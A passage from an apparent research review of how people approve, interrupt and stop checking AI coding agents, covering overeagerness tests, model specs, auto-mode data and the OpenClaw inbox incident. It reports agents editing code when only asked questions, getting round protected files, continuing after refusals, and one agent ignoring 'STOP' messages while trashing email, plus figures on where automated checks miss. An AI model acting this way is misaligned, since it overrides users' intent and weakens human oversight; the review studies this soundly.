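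In this test, agents were always wrong to guess that a user who asked about a problem also wanted it fixed. The guess is understandable, because a manager who asks why a page is slow often hopes somebody will speed it up, and an agent that only ever answered the question would annoy some users. An unsure agent could answer the question and offer to make the change, which would require one more message from the user.

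The rates would be lower under the human checker's standard, which excluded edits to comments and documentation. Lim and Neo estimate that the checker would have accepted 55% of the judge's positive verdicts, which would lower Kimi K3's rate to very roughly 17 sessions in 100.

Starting a test from a real session makes it harder for a model to recognise the test and behave better than usual. When a judge compared the continued sessions with other real ones, it picked the continuation as more realistic 42% of the time, almost the same as the 43% for the original sessions. It picked scenes that a language model had invented from scratch only 29% of the time. The same DeepSeek model served as the judge and the simulated user, which may have affected the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

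In another of Lim and Neo's tests, the agent needed to edit a file that was protected against changes. Each of the three models got around the protection, or tried to, in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. The protection came with no explanation, so an agent could have mistaken it for a fault. After the researchers added a written rule against editing protected files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still did it in 13 sessions.

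A clear written rule is therefore worth having, but with some models a user also needs a restriction that the program enforces. Most behaviour in Lim and Neo's tests was mild, with about seven in ten sessions scoring 1 on an overeagerness scale of 1 to 10.

### What developers tell their models

AI companies publish rules for these situations. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, set out detailed requirements for agents in a version that OpenAI has since replaced. Under that version, the user and the agent should share an understanding of which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. The agent must stay within that scope even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest, but it should ask for a wider scope if that would help.

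For actions within the scope, the 2025 rules told agents to prefer those that are easy to reverse, and to consider a backup or trial run before any that are not. In one example, a user asked an agent to clean up an email account by deleting old promotions and cancelling unread newsletters. The recommended reply offered to archive the promotions instead, and to show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any. By that standard, the agents in the tidy-up test should have asked about the old backup.

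OpenAI's 2025 rules also warned against a scope so narrow that users have to confirm trivial actions, because users could get into the habit of confirming everything. Similarly, OpenAI writes in *our approach to the model spec* that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world.

These rules could allow the mistake in the questions test. Under the 2025 version, a model should assume that someone who pastes in code and failing tests without instructions wants a fix. An agent could apply the same reasoning to a question about slow code. The rules also called for caution when a user's goals are unclear, but mainly to avoid irreversible harm, and a small edit to a file is usually easy to undo.

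OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that models must respect firm safety boundaries and consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions. A new section covers how earlier conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what people want. This context could help an agent recognise when a user is asking a question rather than requesting a change, but it also gives the agent more information to misinterpret.

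In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the two versions of the spec similar in philosophy and practice. He objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. One such case is deciding whether a user who asks about slow code wants it edited.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement than on procedures. It encourages Claude to keep long tasks moving, for instance by making choices that people can easily see and reverse. But it calls for special caution before a destructive action, because pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay then.

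Written rules don't ensure that models comply. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version of its rules that its models did not yet fully follow them. Companies report some of the failures in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Lim and Neo quote two of these reports from 2026. In one, Anthropic described "rare instances" in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to get around restrictions to achieve some version of what a user wanted. In the other, OpenAI reported cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded a user's authorisation to keep a task running.

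Both companies found these cases by monitoring internal use of their models. Monitoring can reveal behaviour that a test would miss, but outside researchers can't examine the data. Even a rare failure can affect many people. If an agent performed a million tasks a day and overstepped in one of every 10,000, it would do so 100 times a day.

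## Usage data on how people approve, interrupt and stop checking agents

Usage logs record whether people approve each of an agent's actions, stop it partway or let it act unchecked. Most of the published figures come from the companies that sell the agents. The figures rarely show whether a user had recently encountered an unrequested change, so they are better evidence of how people oversee agents in general than of how such a change affects them.

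### Why experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience, all of whom had signed up since September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn starts with the user's instruction and ends when the agent stops.

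Auto-approval and interruptions can rise together. Someone who reviews each command can refuse a bad one before it runs, so they have little need to interrupt. Someone who has turned off the approval prompts can only object by stopping the agent. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they oversee the agent and have not necessarily stopped overseeing it.

The change of method probably doesn't explain the whole increase. If experience affected only the share of sessions without approval, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in those sessions and 1% in the others for the average to rise from 5% to 9%. Such a large gap seems unlikely. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Because Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, some new users may have wanted fewer prompts but not yet changed the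 setting.

More interruptions don't necessarily mean that people are guarding against overreach. Anthropic had its model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the largest group, the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

Comparing new users with experienced ones also leaves out everyone who quit. For example, 20 of 100 new users might always let the agent run freely while the other 80 always approve each action. If 50 of those 80 quit, the share who let it run freely rises from 20% to 40%, although nobody has changed their habits. Distrustful users leaving would produce the same gradual rise in auto-approval that Anthropic describes as suggesting "a steady accumulation of trust". The study doesn't report how many people left or why.

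*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reduces this problem by following the same people over time. It covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from AI agents. As these reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. Approval of human-written pull requests fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The study links the shift to reviewers' experience rather than the date, which counts against better agents as the explanation. But reviewers may have learned to give agents clearer tasks, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

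### How often people step in

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they pushed back after it had finished, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. In one session, a user asked the agent to update a project's README file, but it started running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

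People therefore objected to finished work about ten times as often as they stopped work in progress. Objecting afterwards is a reasonable way to oversee edits, but it comes too late for actions that nobody can undo.

Many interruptions came just before the agent would have begun to change things. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to present a finished plan, although plan presentations made up only 0.1% of all its actions. Some of these users may simply have wanted a different plan, but they still stopped the agent at the point when objecting was easiest.

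People pushed back after about 46% of prompts regardless of how much of the code the agent wrote, and their interruption rate stayed between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns. But they kept 65% of the agent's lines when it wrote almost everything, compared with 56% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues say this could reflect either better code or less scrutiny.

SWE-chat also leaves out some of the occasions when people were most dissatisfied, because the logging tool never publishes a session if the programmer abandons the agent's work entirely. The participants were early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool.

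People seem to watch agents least during their longest turns. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* found that a person was active for 30% or less of the turn in 83% of the longest Claude Code turns (the top 0.1%), compared with 9% of ordinary ones. This is partly because a turn ends when the user types something, so only turns that people leave alone can become very long. In some of the long turns, the agent was also just waiting for automated tests to finish.

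### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. The company takes this as a sign that people examine plans but approve prompts without much scrutiny.

Users also have other reasons to reject plans more often. A user who rejects a plan may only want a revision, and Claude Code's approval screen offers "keep planning" as the alternative to accepting. Plans also give people more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that plans and previews of edits give users the most information, while the usual prompt, a raw command on a single line, gives the least.

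*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes an automated reviewer with an even higher approval rate. It judges requests by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it normally works. The reviewer approves about 99% of real requests, but it refused 90.3% of the overeager actions in an artificial test set. Its approval rate is high because nearly all real requests are harmless.

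In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a 93% approval rate, so refusals had fallen from 7% to 3% by August. Meanwhile, more users were writing rules that let routine commands run without a prompt, so the remaining prompts should have been riskier on average, and careful users should have refused more of them. Refusals may have fallen because people were paying less attention or because the agent was making fewer bad requests. The two figures may also cover different groups of users.

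By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost any command. At some time, 62% of users had either run the agent with its permission checks off or told it to stop asking about a type of shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Heavy users count for more in this last figure because it is a share of sessions, and it includes any sessions on disposable machines, where a mistake would do little harm.

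### A test with planted commands

Anthropic also tested directly whether people read permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

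Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The results overlapped as follows:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

These testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but 5% of those it missed, so adding their refusals to auto mode's check would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

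Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The checking model predicts this decline, but tiredness or a wish to finish would also cause it. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the planted prompt appeared. If it didn't, the people who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, for example by clicking faster.

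The experiment shows convincingly that people can approve dangerous commands without noticing them, but it is a poor guide to how often they do so at work. The testers used an environment built for the study, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed, while programmers working on their own projects have more at stake. Under the checking model, people with nothing to lose have no reason to read the commands they approve.

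The testers also had no history with the agent, and none had lost work to an earlier action as part of the experiment. According to the learning model, such a loss would make people start reading again, at least for a while. An experimenter could test this by having the agent visibly delete something in half of the sessions before planting the dangerous command.

Anthropic published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. It also did not report the rate of false alarms in this study, which is needed for a fair comparison because a check that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053. In March, however, Anthropic had found that the check blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions by its own staff, so excessive blocking is unlikely to explain the 89%.

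A bigger problem is that the planted commands were obviously dangerous, whereas overeager actions often look like sensible steps. In March, Anthropic tried the check on 52 real overeager actions from its employees' sessions, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Some of the 52 were included because an employee had refused them, so people had caught at least those.

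In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a pull request does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

Many unrequested changes never reached auto mode's check. As Anthropic described the system in March, edits to files inside the project folder went through without review, on the grounds that the user could inspect and reverse them later. The check would not have stopped an agent that answered a question by rewriting a function in that folder. Auto mode protects people mainly against serious damage, and users still have to find the smaller edits that make up most overreach in real work.

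### Comparing sessions that went wrong

Anthropic's other comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

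These rates are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, so they depend on what the monitoring flags. For example, it might flag 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because the auto-mode sessions ran longer and contained more to flag. If 24 sessions in each mode caused serious harm, the rates would still differ, at 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode.

Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends that they review the agent's actions themselves when it changes important live systems. People who followed that advice would use manual approval where mistakes do the most damage, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

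"Manual approval" may not mean that anyone saw the harmful command, because many users had broad rules that let commands run without a prompt. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, but manual mode obeys them, so the comparison may partly be between auto mode and no check at all.

### Trust, fatigue or distrust of the prompts

A person might turn off the checks because they trust the agent, are tired of answering prompts, or think the prompts are useless. The logs show the same setting in all three cases.

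*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and offers evidence for both fatigue and distrust of the prompts. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. The paper attributes this to the hundreds of prompts that some sessions would otherwise produce. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the user's files, for example because it named only a setup script. Users who switched the checks off because they trusted the agent and then had no trouble would have had little reason to file a report.

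A survey also suggests that people stop checking agents even when they don't feel safe. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven kinds of agent action, such as running destructive commands and reading secret files. Sixty-four percent said they often approved at least one kind without close review. Yet 62% of developers were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands, and 64% about agents having excessive permissions.

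Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. However, hearing about an incident may affect people less than losing their own files, and the survey did not separate the two.

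Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code approved actions without close review almost as often as other developers (61% against 67%). This gives little support to the idea that some developers skip the prompts because they rely on reading the finished code. Reading the code also can't reveal everything the agent did, since an uploaded password leaves no trace in it. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes were more careful about several risky kinds of action, including destructive commands.

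Wu and colleagues also found that developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to review actions less closely and did not use more safeguards to compensate. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's view that experienced users replace approval with active monitoring. Both could be true if people watch the agent's progress but rarely prepare for what they might miss. In the survey, 57% said they watched the output and stepped in when necessary, and 51% said one reason they stepped in was that the agent had changed more than they requested.

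Fatigue and uninformative prompts therefore explain the behaviour at least as well as trust does. If fatigue is the main cause, people who have turned the checks off should accept a check that rarely interrupts them. Anthropic says the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass the checks altogether. A customer story chosen by the vendor is weak evidence, but the prediction would be easy to test with usage data.

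### Automated approval as an unrequested change

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, users had to turn it on. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described Claude Code's existing practice of asking before every edit and command as "a safe default". In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for users who had not asked for it.

Anthropic did more to inform users than Microsoft did with the red X. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a notice appears once in the terminal, at the top of the session, and users can switch back with a keystroke. People who had set a different mode kept it, though the program may ask them once whether they want to change.

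This gives more protection to people who had changed their settings than to people who were happy with the old defaults. A careful user who liked approving each action had no reason to record that preference, because the program already worked that way. To keep doing so, that user has to notice a message that appears once and act on it, even though Anthropic had conceded in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed every action.

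Auto mode, the new default, also nudges the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. Anthropic's February study had called such stops an important kind of oversight. Users also get less practice at judging the agent's actions, as Windows 7 owners did with updates. In *Claude code 新手篇 8.5*, a beginners' guide in Chinese, timwei (2026), a daily user, admits that he or she could barely say what auto mode blocked. The question came up only when auto mode stopped the agent from searching the computer for saved passwords.

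Published reactions are few and mostly measured. Willison (2026), who writes about programming with AI, agreed that constant prompts don't keep people safe, but pointed out that the check still missed 11% of the planted commands and asked for more independent confirmation. Vonk (2026) wrote in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that he had already chosen auto mode in June, but he considered making it the default a different matter because a default also applies to people who have never thought about it. In November, after the default had reached every plan, Ganglani (2026) wrote in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* that Anthropic had made the change "quietly", despite the notice.

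These writers follow the subject closely, so their reactions don't show how ordinary users responded. In an October update to its announcement, Anthropic said that auto mode would soon become the default in most of its Claude apps as well, but it did not say how many Claude Code users had gone back to manual approval. The August change to the default also makes later usage data harder to interpret, because people who now run the agent without prompts may never have touched the setting, whereas before they had usually chosen to.

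Other vendors have moved in the same direction. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often under its automated reviewer than under manual approval. Trębacz and colleagues explain the change as Anthropic does, saying that people tired of prompts switch to full access, write overly broad rules or approve commands they don't understand. One user who had seen the reviewer in a usage report asked on OpenAI's forum what it did and how to disable it (*What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*).

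Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, made automated review the default only for new users, while existing users had to turn it on (Gomes and McPeak, *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*). This approach is consistent with reactance theory, since new users lose no control that they were used to having. About 7% of chats under Cursor's system interrupt the user at least once.

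The OpenAI and Cursor figures measure how rarely the new systems interrupt people, but not how well people were checking before. Neither company reports a test like Anthropic's, so the 13.6% figure still comes from one experiment by one vendor.

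## What agent users report after an unwelcome surprise

Usage logs record which settings people choose but rarely why. To learn what people think when an agent surprises them, researchers have run a small experiment and several interview studies and surveys. There are also first-hand accounts of two public incidents in 2026. Nearly everyone involved was a programmer, a computer science student or an AI researcher, so they probably understood their agents better than most users would.

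### Delegation regret

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, gave 20 computer science undergraduates five everyday tasks to do with OpenClaw. This open-source agent runs on the user's own computer and can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students had all used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent with such a wide range of actions. They worked with made-up documents and a test email account, and rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each task. The averages were:

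| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval before the agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing a draft. All 20 students objected to this in their written comments, and 18 said they wanted a preview. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret". The user understands what the agent did and accepts that the work was competent, but regrets that the agent acted without explicit authorisation. In an automation surprise, by contrast, the user is confused about what the system is doing.

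The email is a poor example of unauthorised action, because the assigned task was to draft and send it. One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still wanted to review it first in case something needed adding or removing. By Qu and colleagues' definition, the action was authorised and so not overeager. The students seem to have regretted not getting to check the email before it was sent.

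Students also gave the email the lowest success rating, so a worse result may explain some of the lost trust. Most considered the email adequate or good, but a better test would compare trust only among those who rated it a full success.

In the planning task, OpenClaw saved the schedule as a file without being asked and without telling the students. Eight of them wrote that this surprised them, but average trust was 3.85, about the same as for the tasks that went smoothly, and few students wanted the agent to ask first. The file could be deleted, and it reduced trust less than an email that students had requested but could not unsend. The average may hide a drop in trust among the eight who were surprised, but it suggests that people care at least as much about whether they can reverse an action, and who else will see it, as about whether they asked for it.

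Pochampally and colleagues similarly argue that high stakes alone don't make people withdraw trust. A student could have lost a grade by submitting the wrong file, but the agent only named the right file and left the submission to the student. They concede that this task differed from the email in several ways, so the study can't show which difference mattered.

The study has other limitations. Each rating came from a single question, and everyone did the tasks in the same order. Before starting, 15 of the 20 participants already listed security and unintended actions among their concerns. Still, the wish for approval was significantly stronger for the email task than for every other task, and chance is unlikely to explain that difference.

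None of the students ruled out using OpenClaw again. Nine said they would use it only for low-risk personal tasks, and seven said they would use it for many daily tasks. These were intentions stated at the end of a 45-minute session. Because every student had the same surprise, we can't tell how many would have set the same limits if OpenClaw had shown them the draft. An experimenter could find out by having the agent ask half of the students before sending.

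### Rules of thumb among programmers

People who use agents at work are also more wary of some actions than others. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 98% were more willing to let an agent read than to grant other kinds of access, 69% were less willing to let it delete files, and 56% would never give it administrator rights. Sixty-four percent also looked more carefully at requests they didn't expect given the task.

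These rules save time because a user can apply them at a glance. They don't help when an agent does something unwanted with a permission that seemed reasonable. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another gave an agent full permission and found that it had added extra files and changed the README, the file that introduces a project. A third refused several requests from Codex, which stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The user could not tell whether the new approach involved anything they had refused.

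Salerno and colleagues don't describe any of the three people giving up their agent. The person whose agent changed other projects said they had come to trust agents more as the tools matured. The person with the altered README often approved requests without much thought because of deadlines. We don't know whether these two formed their habits before or after the surprise, but evidently a surprise of this size doesn't always make someone read every prompt. The third person read requests carefully and found it exhausting.

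Users can also become less cautious as they get used to permission requests. A third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful about these requests over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing similar requests again and again.

Checking the finished work is the main alternative to reading prompts, and programmers take shortcuts there as well. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers relied on four rules of thumb when reviewing an agent's work:

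| Rule of thumb | How an unrequested change could slip through |
|---|---|
| A good plan shows what the agent did | The agent may depart from the plan |
| Code that passes its tests is correct | Tests may still pass after the agent rewrites an unrelated file |
| A quick look will reveal problems | A small edit is easy to miss among many |
| The agent is probably right about unfamiliar subjects | The user can't tell which changes were necessary |

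The right-hand column is an inference from how each shortcut works, since Dhanorkar and colleagues did not measure how many unwanted changes got through. The first two shortcuts mainly help a developer judge whether the agent did the job, so a developer relying on them could miss other changes the agent made.

Some of these developers had shifted their effort to preparing before the agent starts. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. They had also noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour in one session, an agent would begin doing things nobody had asked for. Another had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave everything to the agent, and now wrote detailed specifications first. A third found that an agent that had gone off track rarely recovered when corrected, so they stopped it, rewrote the request and started again.

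Developers who asked the agent to fix its own mistake felt they had to review all the code again after each fix, in case the agent had made unnecessary changes elsewhere. An unwanted edit can therefore take up much more time than reversing it would.

Most of these developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, whereas 69% of respondents to Salerno and colleagues' survey said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that their interviewees had less need to watch because they gave agents small tasks. People may have started watching more closely as they handed over longer jobs.

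### What would persuade people to grant more autonomy

Wu and colleagues asked the developers in their survey what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy, and received 175 usable answers. Two-thirds asked for more reliable agents, but 59% asked for at least one of three other qualities, which one respondent summed up as "bounded, observable and reversible". Of those who answered, 34% wanted agents to work within limits such as permissions, 35% wanted agents to show what they are doing and why, and 19% wanted to be able to limit or undo the damage from a mistake.

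These answers suggest that many people want to know how bad an agent's errors could get as well as how often they happen, so a vendor may not win more autonomy for its agent just by reducing errors. In the earlier calculation of when a prompt is worth reading, this means they want a smaller loss *L* as well as a smaller chance *p* of a bad action. An agent that often makes unwanted edits in a folder with a good backup may be easier to trust than one that rarely makes mistakes but can send email.

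People may not use all the controls they ask for. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58% wanted a lasting record of the agent's actions, but 42% sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning or stopped reading it early because they were short of time, tired or faced with too much information. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20% of developers logged or audited agents' actions. Logs would still help people who read them only after something goes wrong.

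Finer rules may also help less than expected. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that people wrote in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the decision to an automated reviewer. When participants could set standing rules, they mostly chose "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was running. They then explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached.

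A program could instead learn when to ask. In *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026), 21 experienced users of coding agents described how they wanted to supervise them, and 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones. The paper's agent, Hedwig, adjusts its check-ins based on the user's past approvals and refusals. In a small test with a simulated cautious developer, it asked about all four changes that needed approval and about two that didn't. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written rules, asked about two of the four. With a simulated permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none.

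Agents that learn from approvals treat them as evidence of what the user prefers. Salerno and colleagues warn that approvals may instead reflect fatigue or deadline pressure. If a tired user approves a series of edits without reading them, the agent could learn to stop asking about similar edits, and the user would then have fewer chances to notice a bad one.

How much autonomy people grant also depends heavily on who they are. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2%. This can still be consistent with Pochampally and colleagues' conclusion that trust depends on the task, because a category like "testing" covers both harmless and dangerous actions, while the students were reacting to one specific action, an email they couldn't unsend. The remaining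 70% of the variation includes differences in how each developer treats each activity.

None of these surveys can measure how many people abandon agents, because all of them recruited people who use one. The closest evidence is that 38% of Wu and colleagues' respondents worked without an agent on tasks where guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the job themselves. Continued use at work is weak evidence of trust, because some people can't stop using an agent even if they want to. One developer complained that the agent created more work than it saved, but added, "Unfortunately we are very pressured to use it."

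### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue lost control of her OpenClaw agent in a real inbox. Yue directs research at Meta on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenClaw was running on her Mac mini and was already archiving old email from some of her accounts. She asked it to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to.

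This had worked for weeks on what Yue called her "toy inbox". Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, the condensing of a long session. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, she explained that the agent lost her original instruction during compaction. It then started moving everything older than 15 February to the trash, except messages on a keep list.

Yue was following on her phone. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what was going on. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept issuing commands. She ran to the Mac mini and shut the agent down there. She didn't explain in her posts why her messages had no effect.

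Accounts of the damage differ. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports that hundreds of emails were deleted. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete them. The command shown in the director's screenshot was meant to move messages to the trash, so she may have been able to recover some or all of them.

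Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success had made her overconfident, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Testing on a small inbox first was sensible, but it could not reveal a fault that appears only in a large one. If she had started with the learning model's Beta(1, 19) belief, a 5% chance of failure each day, 30 days without a failure would have lowered her estimate to 1/50, or 2%. That would be fair for the small inbox, but her estimate for an inbox large enough to trigger compaction should have stayed near 5%, because she had no new evidence about it.

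Yue's instruction and her stop messages were both text, so they could work only if the agent took them into account. Shutting down the program worked because it didn't depend on how the agent responded. With read-only access to that inbox, OpenClaw could have lost the instruction without doing any harm.

Afterwards the agent apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. As with the apologetic robot in the laboratory, the apology doesn't show that anyone has fixed the cause. Unless the agent stored the promise somewhere permanent, another compaction could remove it, as the earlier one removed the instruction.

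Yue does not appear to have said publicly whether she later let OpenClaw back into her inbox, restricted it or stopped using it. Her case is good evidence of how a careful person can come to trust an agent too much, but it doesn't show how such a person responds over the following months.

Her post may have influenced people who had lost nothing themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that it had close to 10 million views, and IBTimes UK quotes one reply: "I'll stick to my supervised use of AI for now." Futurism's *Safety Last* reports that Meta and other companies banned OpenClaw from work machines, but it attributes the bans to the agent's popularity with employees, not to Yue's accident.

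### Three changes to Claude Code

Yue saw her agent go wrong within minutes. In March and April 2026, Claude Code users spent weeks trying to work out whether theirs had got worse. Anthropic later traced their complaints to three changes of its own:

| Change | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's old reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
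| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April |

Anthropic meant the instruction to shorten a wordy new model's answers, but it also made the agent's code worse. It limited the model to 25 words between actions and 100 in the final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks without finding a problem. After the release, the company ran a broader set of tests, and performance dropped by 3% on one of them.

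At least one of the changes affected users on all but about six days between 4 March and 20 April. The bug also made some users reach their usage limits faster, which gave them a second complaint with no obvious link to the first. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual feedback. Its own staff often used different versions of the program and didn't see the problems.

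Some users collected their own evidence. The best-known audit covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 agent actions. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed it as a complaint on GitHub. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* connected the GitHub account to her through a LinkedIn post. According to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), Ben Vanik did the data analysis. He posted his text separately as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026).

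According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, the audit reported that Claude Code was reasoning less and had begun editing code before studying it. This would make unwanted edits more likely, since an agent that hasn't read the surrounding code is less able to tell what it should leave alone.

The audit is useful evidence that one heavy user's sessions changed, but it has serious weaknesses as a measurement. Vanik notes that Claude wrote the report from his data. He says Claude had also deleted his January logs, so he had only summaries for the month he considered normal. The work he gave the agent may have changed between January and March. He saw the decline begin in February, before any of the three changes, so those changes can't explain all of it.

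The report linked the decline to a February change that hid the model's reasoning. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the change affected only the display, not how much the model reasoned. He said most people didn't look at the reasoning, and those who wanted to could turn the summaries back on. Even if he was right, the change came shortly before users needed to find out why the agent was behaving differently, and it removed something they could have inspected.

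Anthropic published its full explanation on 23 April and reset all subscribers' usage limits. It promised to have more of its staff use the same version as customers, to test every change to the model's standing instructions more broadly, and to release changes gradually if they might make the agent less capable. It also thanked the users who had sent feedback or posted reproducible examples and said they had made it possible to find the problems, so complaints did work as oversight, though slowly.

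Willison (2026) took Anthropic's explanation as confirmation that the complaints had a real basis, but others remained suspicious. Fortune (2026) quotes a user who appreciated the explanation but wrote, "I don't trust that all issues have been resolved." Several users felt "gaslit" because they thought Anthropic had denied a problem that it now admitted. A commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that the company had deleted old reasoning to save money and used faster responses as "a convenient excuse".

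As trust theory predicts, a technical explanation did little to reassure people who doubted the company's motives. Their suspicion that Anthropic was cutting its own costs had some basis, since according to Anthropic, the deletion was meant to make resuming a session cheaper for users as well as faster. But that doesn't show that the company was trying to save itself money.

### Staying on an old version or switching

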